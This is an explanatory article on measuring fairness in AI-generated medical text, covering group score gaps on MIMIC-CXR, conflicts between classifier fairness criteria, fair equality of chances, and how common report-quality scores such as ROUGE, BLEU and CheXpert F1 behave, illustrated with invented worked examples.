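# Fairness metrics for AI-generated medical text, and why they can disagree

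## Generated medical text and gaps between patient groups

A fairness metric for AI-generated medical text is a number meant to show whether a language model (a program trained on very large collections of writing to produce text) writes equally well for different groups of patients. Researchers usually compare sexes, races or age bands, because an average over all patients can look good while one group gets noticeably worse text.

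### What the models write

In report generation, the model writes a radiology report from a medical image, most often a chest X-ray. In summarisation, it condenses a longer text. One common task is to turn the "findings" section of a radiology report, which lists what the image shows, into the "impression", a brief conclusion. Other tasks are to summarise a whole patient record or a research paper. In question answering, the model answers questions that patients or clinicians ask in ordinary words, sometimes about an attached picture such as a photograph of a skin lesion.

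AI report generation is moving towards hospitals. Aidoc announced in June 2026 that its software for drafting chest X-ray reports had won a Breakthrough Device Designation from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up a device's review but does not authorise its sale. A company announcement from November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports the same designation for a rival product. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes one intended use of generated reports, as first drafts that a radiologist checks and edits.

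To test a model that generates medical text, researchers need a reference text to compare its output with. For X-rays, they usually have one already, because a radiologist wrote a report on each image when the patient came in. For summarisation, the reference text is a human-written summary. For patients' questions, there may be no reference text.

A reference text can be wrong about the patient. In one large chest X-ray study covered by the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, expert readers found 73.3% of the radiologists' reports acceptable, compared with 70.5% of the AI-written ones. Radiologists missed findings at a rate of 17.8%, and the AI at 18.5%. A score against a reference text therefore measures agreement with what one radiologist wrote on one occasion. If radiologists wrote hastier reports for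 some group of patients, a model that produced similar reports would score well on that group.

### From text scores to a gap

A text score is a number given to one generated text. Word-overlap scores count the words or phrases that the generated text shares with the reference text. Clinical scores compare the medical findings in the two texts and try to ignore the wording. Either way, the basic fairness measurement has the same steps: score every text, average the scores within each group, and subtract one average from the other. In symbols, if $s_i$ is the text score for patient $i$, and group A has $n_A$ patients, then

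$$M_A = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} s_i, \qquad \text{gap} = M_A - M_B .$$

$M_A$ is the group score of group A. The table below gives an example with six invented patients and scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. It compares a model before and after its developer retrained it to do better on group B.

| Patient | Group | Text score, first model | Text score, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
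| 1 | A | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 2 | A | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 3 | A | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 4 | B | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 5 | B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 6 | B | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| **Group score** | A | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| **Group score** | B | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| **Gap** | A minus B | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The first model writes better text for group A. Retraining overcorrected this, so the retrained model writes better text for group B by the same amount. A researcher who records only the size of the gap will get 0.09 for both models and conclude that retraining had no effect, when it reversed which group gets the worse text.

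Published formulas often drop the sign of the gap between groups. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) define the gap as the highest group score minus the lowest, which can never be negative. This makes sense because with five racial groups there is no single pair to subtract, but the reader then needs the group scores as well to know who is worse off. The group scores also matter because, as Bhosale and colleagues point out, a model that writes equally bad reports for everyone has a gap of zero.

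Some text scores count errors, so lower is better and a positive gap means that group A is worse served. Any gap also describes group averages, and individual patients can differ from them. Under the first model, patient 6 in the worse-served group got a higher score than patient 2 in the better-served group.

### MIMIC-CXR

Most of the fairness studies on generated reports use one dataset, MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*. It covers every patient who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016, and includes all the chest X-rays those patients had anywhere at the hospital in those years. It contains 377,110 images in 227,835 studies from 65,379 patients, where a "study" means the images that belong to one report. (MIT's online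 documentation for the project gives 64,588 patients but the same numbers of images and studies.) Researchers can use the dataset for free after they take a course on research with human subjects and sign a data agreement. The review *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024) called it the largest dataset for the task at that time and one of the field's main choices.

The average patient in the dataset has about 3.5 studies, so patients who return often, and are presumably sicker, count more toward a group's score unless researchers correct for it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, did so by randomly picking one X-ray and its report for each patient who had several.

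Besides the image, the radiologists also had a short note on the patient's condition and the reason for the examination, according to Johnson and colleagues. They could view earlier X-rays beside the new one and overlay the patient's demographic details. A model that receives only the new image has no evidence that a shadow has grown since last week, yet the reference text may mention it. Bhosale and colleagues removed records that referred to an earlier visit. Where researchers leave such records in, a group with more follow-up X-rays could score lower for that reason alone.

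MIMIC-CXR also comes from a single hospital. In *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, Barlas (2025) examined MIMIC-IV, the larger collection of hospital records that includes MIMIC-CXR, and warned that patients at one Boston teaching hospital may not represent even Boston, let alone other places. A gap in MIMIC-CXR is therefore evidence of how a model performs on these patients and these radiologists' prose, and it may or may not appear elsewhere.

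### Who counts as a member of a group

Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies and found that researchers most often looked at race or ethnicity and at gender. Some looked at age, and a few at language, disability or socioeconomic status. Researchers who study chest X-ray reports mostly compare groups by sex, race and age, because those are the labels available to them.

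The labels come from MIMIC-IV, which researchers link to the reports by patient number because the creators of MIMIC-CXR removed the header that held patient information. Race and language come from the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer system. Staff enter them anew at each admission, and according to MIT's documentation, the entries may change between stays. The same person can be recorded as White for one stay and "other" for the next. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a study of heart scans from the same hospital, resolved such conflicts by using each patient's most frequent label.

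It is not entirely clear who chose the demographic labels. Chen and colleagues describe race and sex in these data as self-reported. Barlas found sex described inconsistently, as the patient's "genotypical sex" in one document and the "administrative gender" in another, with no explanation in either of whether it came from a form, an identity card or a clerk's impression. Age seems more reliable, although MIMIC-IV gives every patient over 89 the same value. This does not affect a "65 and over" group, but it rules out comparing ages among the very old.

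Evidence from other hospitals suggests that recorded race can be quite inaccurate. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, compared children's records with what their parents reported. Race matched exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system. Adults' records may be better. In a survey of 117 patients, *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* found a mismatch for 13%. Klinger and colleagues, in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, found that records correctly identified 70.9% of patients who called themselves Black and 98.8% of those who did not. None of these figures is for MIMIC-IV, so they don't show how inaccurate recorded race is there.

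Wrong group labels can change the gap even when the reports stay the same. Suppose a clerk had entered patient 5 in the table above under group A. The first model's group scores would become 0.52 and 0.505, and the gap would fall from 0.09 to 0.015. If the clerk had misfiled patient 6 instead, the gap would have grown to about 0.11. With thousands of patients, labeling errors that are unrelated to the quality of the text usually shrink the gap, because each group's average then includes some of the other group's patients.

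Researchers also define patient groups differently, so "the gap by race on MIMIC-CXR" can be a different quantity from one paper to the next. Chen and colleagues split age at 65 and compared Black with White patients. In their MIMIC-CXR training data, 63% of patients were White and 19% were Black, so the comparison by race left out the remaining 18%. Bhosale and colleagues used three age bands, with cuts at 45 and 65. They kept the four most common racial labels, pooled the rest as "Others", and dropped patients with missing labels.

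Comparing patients by one attribute at a time can also hide gaps between intersectional groups, which consist of patients who share two or more attributes, such as Black women or White men over 65. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray model called UniRG-CXR. The text score is the inverse of an error score, so higher is better. Women averaged 1.01 and men 1.02, a gap of −0.01. Among White patients, though, women scored 0.11 higher than men, and among non-White patients they scored 0.12 lower. These two gaps nearly cancel when the groups are combined. None of the paper's twelve comparisons was statistically significant, so these differences could easily be due to chance, but real gaps could cancel in the same way.

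### Three things called bias

So far, "worse served" has meant that a group gets lower-quality text, but much of the literature on bias in medical AI is about something other than text quality.

A model can write worse reports for one patient group than for another. For example, it might miss more fractures in older patients than in younger ones, even if its reports never mention age. Bhosale and colleagues note that radiology reports rarely contain even a "he" or "she". The model may still pick up group differences from the image, since earlier research found that models can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray. Measuring the gap between group scores helps find this kind of bias.

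A model can also treat the same case differently depending on the patient's identity. For example, given two written case descriptions that are identical except that one patient is a man and the other a woman, it might recommend a heart test only for the man. Researchers look for this with an identity-swap test, in which they change only the patient's stated identity and compare the resulting texts. Different treatment can occur without a gap in quality between groups, and a gap can occur without different treatment. If older patients' X-rays are harder to read, a model that takes no account of age will still do worse on them. A model could also treat men and women differently while making as many mistakes on men as on women, which would leave no gap in quality.

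Stereotyped content is text that reinforces a demeaning or narrow picture of a group, such as a summary that calls a patient "non-compliant" when nothing in the record supports it. Such a summary could still get a high clinical score if all its diagnoses are correct.

Suenghataiphorn and colleagues draw similar distinctions in their review, calling them performance disparities, allocative harm (unfair distribution of care or opportunities) and representational harm. The match is only rough because they used "performance disparities" for anything that did not fit the other two. They cite seven studies for representational harm, four for allocative harm and two for performance disparities. The small number for performance disparities does not show that uneven quality is rare, because they excluded studies that looked only at the accuracy of a model's answers, where one would expect to find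 it.

Even when researchers look only for gaps in quality, which group appears worse off can depend on how they score the text. Chen and colleagues found that the same set of chest X-ray reports can look worse for White patients when researchers count shared words and worse for Black patients when they compare clinical findings. Both results may be calculated correctly, so it is not obvious which group the model is failing.

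## Why fairness criteria for classifiers do not carry over to free text

Researchers defined fairness mathematically for classifiers well before language models could draft a radiology report. Classifiers are programs that pick from a fixed set of answers, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The definitions conflict with one another even for a single yes/no diagnosis, and they rely on things that a written report does not have.

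### Three criteria for a yes/no diagnosis

Suppose a classifier flags a patient if their chest X-ray seems to show pneumonia. Let $Y = 1$ if the patient has pneumonia and $\hat{Y} = 1$ if the classifier flags them; both are 0 otherwise. Call the two patient groups A and B.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of patients in each group:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid B).$$

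Demographic parity, which requires a classifier to flag the same percentage of patients in each group, takes no account of who is ill. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a classifier could select patients accurately in one group and badly in the other and still pass, as long as the percentages match. And if pneumonia is more common in group A than in group B, a classifier that is always right will fail.

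Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead. Under this criterion, the classifier's answer may depend on the group only through the patient's true condition:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y, A) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y, B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

This means that each of two error rates must be the same across patient groups. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the classifier misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without pneumonia whom it flags. Clinicians would call this equal sensitivity and specificity.

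Equal predictive value starts from the flag. Among the patients whom the classifier flags, the same share must really have pneumonia in each group:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{Y} = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{Y} = 1, B).$$

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia. A doctor who sees a flag will care about the PPV because it shows how far to trust the flag. A patient with pneumonia has more reason to care about the false negative rate.

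### Where the criteria conflict

The conflict became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the difference in error rates followed from the equal predictive value, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

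The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let $p$ be the prevalence of pneumonia in a group of $N$ patients. The classifier correctly flags $Np(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ patients and wrongly flags $N(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$. A fraction PPV of all flags is correct and the rest are wrong, so

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})} = \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}.$$

Rearranging this gives Chouldechova's identity:

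$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot (1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different prevalences, their false positive rates have to differ. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
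| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **FPR** | **0.20** | **0.05** |
| Share of all patients flagged | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A patient without pneumonia is four times as likely to get a false alarm in group A as in group B. The developer could raise the false positive rate in group B to 0.20 to match, but the classifier would then wrongly flag 160 patients there instead of 40, and only half of its flags in group B would be correct. The classifier also fails demographic parity, which would require it to flag 500 patients in group B, as it does in group A. At least 300 of those patients would not have pneumonia.

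A classifier that produces no false positives is an exception, because its PPV is 1 and its FPR is 0 at any prevalence.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions. In each group, about 30% of the patients given a 30% probability of pneumonia should have it, and likewise for every other probability. The average probability given to patients with pneumonia should be the same in both groups, and so should the average given to patients without it. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same prevalence, and they can nearly hold only if one of these is nearly true. The proof applies to any method of assigning probabilities, including human judgment, so a better algorithm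 would not avoid the conflict unless it were perfect.

Mathematics does not settle which criterion to give up. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) trace the conflict to different moral assumptions about which people are alike. Equalized odds treats patients with the same true condition as alike, equal predictive value treats those with the same prediction as alike, and demographic parity treats everyone as alike. For a diagnosis, the assumption behind equalized odds seems the most natural, because patients' needs depend on whether they are ill. But a doctor acting on a flag also has good reason to want it to mean the same thing for every patient. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls choosing a metric a policy decision, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening.

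Researchers have since proposed many more criteria. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, screened 820 records and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 articles. Only 19 of the 63 were designed for health care, and only one measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do patients more good than harm. They judged the clinical validation of these metrics inadequate. They also advise against combining the two error rates of equalized odds into one number, and prefer setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group to pursuing exact equality whatever the consequences.

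Few people seem to use fairness metrics for classifiers. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers 45 high-impact articles on risk models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, found in a search in late 2023, and none of them evaluated a fairness metric. Researchers on medical text therefore have little clinical experience with these criteria to draw on, even from the yes/no predictions the criteria were made for.

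Most of the 63 metrics compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which makes sense only if the records are sound. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, the preprint of the same review, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) contrast biopsies, which are a reliable record of whether a man has aggressive prostate cancer, with past healthcare costs, which are a poor record of how much care people need. An American program that used costs to measure need underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs were lower because they had historically had less access to care. A radiologist's report lies somewhere between the two, since it is one expert's reading of the image.

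### What free text removes

Equalized odds compares patients from A and B who have the same $Y$. Hardt and colleagues note that it formally applies to targets of any kind, so $Y$ could be the reference text and $\hat{Y}$ the generated text. But hardly any two patients have the same reference text, apart from stock phrases for normal X-rays. Reducing each report to ten yes/no findings does not help much, because they allow 1,024 combinations, many of which would contain few patients or none.

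Researchers have to simplify further, which is when the differences between free text and a classifier's output start to matter. A classifier predicts a single label with a single correct answer, uses a threshold, and can make only a few kinds of error. Its answer is often clearly linked to what happens to the patient.

Whether a generated text counts as correct depends on which labels are used to score it. Suppose the reference text reads "Right lower lobe pneumonia. Small left effusion" (an effusion is fluid around the lung), and the generated text reads "Left lower lobe pneumonia. No effusion." The generated text is correct if the only label is whether pneumonia is present, but it contains two errors if the labels also include the side and the effusion. A model that often confused left and right for one patient group would therefore look fair on the pneumonia label.

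There is also no single correct text. For a healthy patient, "The lungs are clear and the heart size is normal" and "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" are both good reports, though they share almost no words. Longer texts allow even more variation, since a surgeon and a family doctor may want quite different summaries of the same patient record. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, add that a model can respond differently to identical prompts. The same patient could get a good report on one run and a bad one on the next.

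The threshold is the cut-off at which a classifier's probability becomes a yes. Moving it trades missed cases against false alarms, and Hardt and colleagues use this to achieve equalized odds by setting different thresholds for different groups. A written report has no such cut-off for a developer to move. Instead it has phrases like "cannot exclude pneumonia", and researchers must decide whether these mean yes or no. Here is an invented example with 100 older and 100 younger patients, all of whom have pneumonia:

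| Wording of the generated report | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | 60 | 75 |
| "Cannot exclude pneumonia" | 25 | 5 |
| No mention of pneumonia | 15 | 20 |

If the hedged phrase counts as yes, the model finds 85% of cases in older patients and 80% in younger ones. If it counts as no, the figures are 60% and 75%. On the same 200 reports, the model therefore does 5 points better for older patients under the first rule and 15 points worse under the second. Both rules are defensible, because a careful doctor might respond to a hedge by ordering another test, while a busy one might move on.

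A yes/no classifier can make only two kinds of error, a miss and a false alarm. A generated report can also give the wrong side, size or severity, describe a nonexistent change since an earlier scan, contradict itself, or leave out something that no label records. Suppose the reference report reads "8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. Recommend CT in three months", and the generated report mentions the nodule but not the CT scan. A checklist of findings would contain "nodule: yes" for both reports, so they would match, but the patient might go without the scan that would have shown whether the nodule was cancer. If the radiologist had also forgotten to recommend the scan, even a careful comparison of the full texts would not reveal the omission.

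The link between errors and harm is not always clear for classifiers either. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz) argues that fairness is about the consequences of decisions, and that a prediction is not yet a decision. Still, if a hospital offers a biopsy to every patient whom a classifier flags, one can roughly estimate the harm from a false alarm. But an effusion missing from a draft report may change nothing for a patient whose doctors already know about it, while for another patient it may delay a cancer diagnosis. If the radiologist who edits the draft notices the omission, correcting it takes half a minute.

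Comparing average text scores between groups avoids these difficulties but does not solve them. The most similar classifier criterion is equal accuracy, which requires the average error to be the same in each group. Heidari and colleagues object that equal accuracy does not distinguish errors that harm a person from errors that benefit them. Matos and colleagues similarly advise against comparing overall accuracy because it combines different types of error. Both objections apply to the gap in a text score, unless the score gives more weight to the errors that matter more.

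### The same conflict inside a report

The conflict between fairness criteria remains in free text. A report contains many yes/no findings, and researchers can check whether the generated text mentions each one correctly, mentions it wrongly or omits it. These counts fill the same table as a classifier's answers, so Chouldechova's identity holds for them.

Suppose the numbers in the first table came from generated reports. A mention of pneumonia would be correct 80% of the time in both groups, but patients without pneumonia would be four times as likely to have it mentioned in their report if they were in group A rather than group B. One researcher could call the model fair because its statements are equally reliable in both groups, and another could call it unfair because patients without pneumonia are falsely diagnosed more often in group A.

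A chest X-ray report may cover a dozen findings, and few will have exactly the same prevalence in both groups. An enlarged heart, for example, is more common in older people. The conflict therefore arises for many findings at once, and it can favour different groups for different findings. Older patients might get more false mentions of an enlarged heart and younger patients more false mentions of pneumonia. Combining these errors into a single fairness figure requires deciding how much weight each gets. Prevalence also affects F1, a common summary of correct and incorrect findings, even when the error rates stay the same.

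### Fair equality of chances

Truong and colleagues propose a definition of fairness for generated content that does not require a label or a threshold. It comes from a principle called fair equality of chances, which Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2024), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, set out for decisions based on predictions. A system $h$ is fair in this sense if

$$F_h(b \mid s, d) = F_h(b \mid s', d)$$

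for every value of $d$ and any two groups $s$ and $s'$. Here $b$ is the harm or benefit that a person receives from the system's output, and $F_h$ is its distribution, that is, how many people receive how much. The letter $d$ stands for morally decisive factors, which can justify a difference in outcome, and $s$ for morally arbitrary ones, which cannot. In words, people who are alike in the factors that matter should face the same prospects of harm and benefit, whatever group they belong to.

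One premise of the definition is that fairness concerns what happens to people. The quantity to compare is therefore $b$, rather than the text or its score. Two patients can get very different reports and still be treated fairly if the reports benefit them equally.

It also assumes that some differences in outcome are justified. Truong and colleagues mention needs, rights and merit as possible grounds. In medicine, need is the obvious ground. For example, a report on a collapsed lung should reach a doctor sooner than one on a healthy chest.

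Other attributes are arbitrary and must not make a difference. Truong and colleagues mainly mean attributes that mark social groups, such as race, gender and age, but they hold that whether an attribute is arbitrary depends on the context.

A further premise is that equal average benefit is not enough to make a system fair. Suppose every patient in group A gets a benefit score of 0.80, while in group B nine patients in ten get 0.85 and the tenth gets 0.35. Both averages are 0.80, so the gap is zero. The system is still unfair under the definition, because only patients in group B risk getting a very bad report.

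Finally, the distributions must match at each level of need. A model that served group A better in mild cases and group B better in severe ones would fail this requirement, even if the differences cancelled out overall.

#### A case where sex and age matter

Chest X-rays sometimes show a collapsed vertebra, which can be a sign of osteoporosis (fragile bones). A helpful report would recommend a bone density scan. Osteoporosis is more common in women and in older people, so a good model will probably recommend more scans for women than for men. This difference would be unfair under demographic parity, and also under an identity-swap test that requires exactly the same text for a man and a woman.

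To apply the definition of Truong and colleagues, one has to decide whether sex and age are arbitrary or decisive factors, and either choice can lead to an unacceptable result. If they are arbitrary and no other factor counts as decisive, the extra scans for women look unfair again. If sex is decisive, no difference between men and women can be unfair, even if the model's output hardly ever mentions osteoporosis in men.

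A better approach is to treat the patient's fracture risk as the deciding factor. Doctors can estimate this risk with a calculator such as FRAX, which takes age and sex into account. Sex and age then affect the recommendation only through the risk. Suppose that among patients with a 20% risk of a major fracture in the next ten years, the model recommends a scan for 80% of the women and 50% of the men. This is unfair because these men and women have the same need. It would be fair for women to get more scans overall if that only reflected their higher average risk.

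The definition handles this case well, provided the risk estimates are equally good for both sexes. It is less helpful when some patients' images are harder to interpret, because it does not settle whether image clarity counts as a decisive factor. Suppose the model misses more collapsed vertebrae in older patients because their X-rays are less clear. Truong and colleagues allow that a coding assistant might reasonably work better for users who know some programming, and by analogy a report generator might reasonably work better on clear images. But an older patient with a collapsed vertebra needs the diagnosis just as much as a younger one, which suggests that image clarity explains the worse reports without justifying them. Still, if no model or radiologist could do better on those images, it seems odd to call this model unfair.

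#### The objection that it leaves the hard choices open

Someone still has to choose what counts as harm, which factors are decisive and which are arbitrary, and people disagree about these choices. A developer could make almost any gap disappear by declaring more factors decisive until too few patients were alike to compare.

Truong and colleagues accept that their framework does not resolve such disagreements. They reply that every fairness metric already contains an answer to these questions, usually an unstated one, and that domain experts and the affected communities can dispute the assumptions once they are explicit. They analyse three existing metrics for stereotypes in generated text and find that all three rest on the assumption that no factor ever justifies a difference between groups. One of these metrics counts words that distinguish texts about a marginalised group from texts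 about a dominant one. Truong and colleagues say that it should leave out words that are there for good reason, such as medical terms specific to a group.

This seems a fair reply, but a hospital cannot use the definition to find out whether a model is fair until it has made those choices, and two hospitals could reach opposite verdicts on the same reports. They could still see exactly where they disagree, which is harder if each publishes only a gap.

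A model can meet the definition, or achieve a gap of zero, by serving everyone equally badly. Heidari and colleagues discuss an alternative that permits an inequality when it makes the worst-off group better off. That alternative rules out levelling down, or narrowing a gap by making the output worse for the better-served group.

### Which harm to compare

Comparing distributions of harm requires first specifying which harm is meant. Unequal quality, allocative harm and representational harm can all occur in one text. For example, a model summarising a woman's visit to the emergency department for chest pain might omit an abnormal heart tracing, an error it makes more often for women than for men (unequal quality). The same summary might also advise against seeing a specialist when the model would have recommended one for a man with the same results (allocative harm), and call her "hysterical"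 (representational harm).

The literature does not use terms for harm consistently. According to Truong and colleagues, earlier work on predictive AI distinguished five harms: allocative harm, unequal quality of service, stereotyping, denigration and a narrower kind of representational harm. Work on generative AI often groups all but allocative harm as "representational harm". Truong and colleagues do the same and include unequal performance in that group, whereas the review by Suenghataiphorn and colleagues keeps performance disparities separate. A finding of "representational harm" can therefore mean that a model's text insults a group of patients or that the model misses more of their fractures.

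For medical text, it is better to measure errors in the findings, such as a missed fracture, separately from demeaning language, because a check for one will not reveal the other.

Unequal quality can also lead to allocative harm. If a draft report omits a nodule and nobody notices, the patient does not get a follow-up scan. If the radiologist notices, the patient gets the same care as anyone else, and only the radiologist's time is lost. The same gap in quality could therefore be serious in a hospital where radiologists are too busy to check drafts properly and nearly harmless in one where they have time.

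Truong and colleagues recommend prioritizing harms by how often they occur, how severe they are and how they are distributed across groups. For a medical system, they suggest that biases which could lead to misdiagnosis in under-served communities might come before differences in style or formatting. A plain gap in group scores does not by itself distinguish the two. It replaces $b$ with a text score and holds no decisive factor constant, so it could reflect missed diagnoses or a difference in style, depending on what the score counts.

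## What the common scores for medical text count

Text scores reward different things, which is easiest to see on a small invented example. A radiologist wrote this reference text: "Heart is enlarged. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." (A pneumothorax is air around the lung.) Two models wrote reports on the same X-ray:

- Text A: "Heart is normal. No left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."
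- Text B: "Cardiomegaly with trace fluid at the left base and no pneumothorax."

Text A misses both abnormalities. Text B is right, because cardiomegaly is the medical term for an enlarged heart and trace fluid at the base of the lung is a small effusion.

### Word-overlap scores

ROUGE-1 counts single words. If the reference text has $m$ words, the generated text has $n$, and they share $o$, then

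$$\text{recall} = \frac{o}{m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{o}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-1 F1} = \frac{2o}{m+n}.$$

A word that appears twice in one text and once in the other counts as one shared word. Text A has 9 words and shares 7 of the reference text's 9, so its F1 is 14/18, or 0.78. Text B has 11 words and shares only "left", "no" and "pneumothorax", so its F1 is 6/20, or 0.30.

ROUGE-L replaces $o$ with the length of the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Here the shared words are in the same order, so the results are again 0.78 and 0.30.

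BLEU looks at runs of adjacent words. Let $p_k$ be the share of the generated text's $k$-word runs that also occur in the reference text. BLEU-$K$ is the geometric mean of these shares up to length $K$, times a penalty for texts shorter than the reference:

$$\text{BLEU-}K = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-m/n}\right)\left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_K\right)^{1/K}.$$

Not counting punctuation, text A shares 7 of its 9 words and 5 of its 8 two-word runs with the reference text, so its BLEU-2 is 0.70. Text B shares 3 of its 11 words and 1 of its 10 two-word runs, so its BLEU-2 is 0.17. Text B's BLEU-4 is zero because it shares no three-word run with the reference text.

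These scores weight "is" and "effusion" equally. Text A replaces "small" with "no", which reverses the diagnosis but counts as only one mismatched word. Text B uses the correct synonym "cardiomegaly" and loses as much for it as it would for a wrong diagnosis.

BERTScore is an attempt to give credit for synonyms. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and words with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. If $g_j$ and $r_i$ are the lists for the generated and reference words, then

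$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_i \cos(g_j, r_i), \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_j \cos(g_j, r_i), \qquad \text{BERTScore} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The cosine is close to 1 for similar lists. "Fluid" can now get partial credit for "effusion", but so can "normal" for "enlarged", since the two words appear in similar sentences. BERTScore can't be worked out by hand, and its value depends on the settings used. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *RadEval* that researchers have computed it with different language models and numbers of layers, and with or without rescaling.

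### Scores that extract findings

CheXpert F1 starts with a labelling tool, a program that reads a report and decides for each of 14 labels whether the finding is present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. The labels include pneumonia, fracture, support devices such as tubes, and "No Finding". The original CheXpert tool uses hand-written rules, and CheXbert is a neural network that does the same job. Researchers run the tool on both texts and count the findings marked present in both (TP), only in the generated text (FP) and only in the reference text (FN):

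$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Text A has no positive finding in common with the reference text, so it scores 0. Text B's score depends on whether the tool recognises "trace fluid at the left base". The table assumes the tool recognises "cardiomegaly" and reads the reference text correctly.

| The tool reads "trace fluid" as | TP | FP | FN | F1 of text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
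| None of the 14 labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung itself) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The report is equally good in all three rows. Misreading the reference text distorts the score in a similar way. If the tool did not recognise "heart is enlarged" in the reference, text B's correct mention of an enlarged heart would count as a false positive.

Labelling tools do make such mistakes. *CheXbert* (2020) gives examples in which the CheXpert rules marked a finding as present because they misread a negation or an expression of doubt. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts checked the labels of 120 MIMIC-CXR images. At least one expert disagreed with the label on 71 images, and the original report supported the expert on 61 of these. According to *CheXpert Plus* (2024), CheXbert also has a limit of 512 tokens (words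 or pieces of words), so it may miss the end of a long report.

Even with perfect labels, CheXpert F1 takes no account of side, size or any disease outside the list.

Researchers usually pool the counts over many reports before they compute F1, so a group's score is a single F1 rather than an average of the scores of individual reports. "Micro" F1 also pools the 14 findings, so common findings dominate it. "Macro" F1 averages the separate F1 scores for each finding, which gives a rare finding such as fracture as much weight as a common one such as effusion. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the report-writing model ARIVE a micro F1 of 0.603 but a macro F1 of 0.437 on the same MIMIC-CXR reports. ARIVE beat six other models on every clinical score in that comparison but did not come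 first on BLEU-4, ROUGE-L or a third word-overlap score.

RadGraph-F1 does not use a fixed list of diseases. A program marks the entities in each text, which are body parts and observations, and labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain. It also marks relations, such as "effusion" being located at "pleural". In its original form, the score is the average of two F1s:

$$\text{RadGraph-F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{\text{entities}} + F1_{\text{relations}}\right).$$

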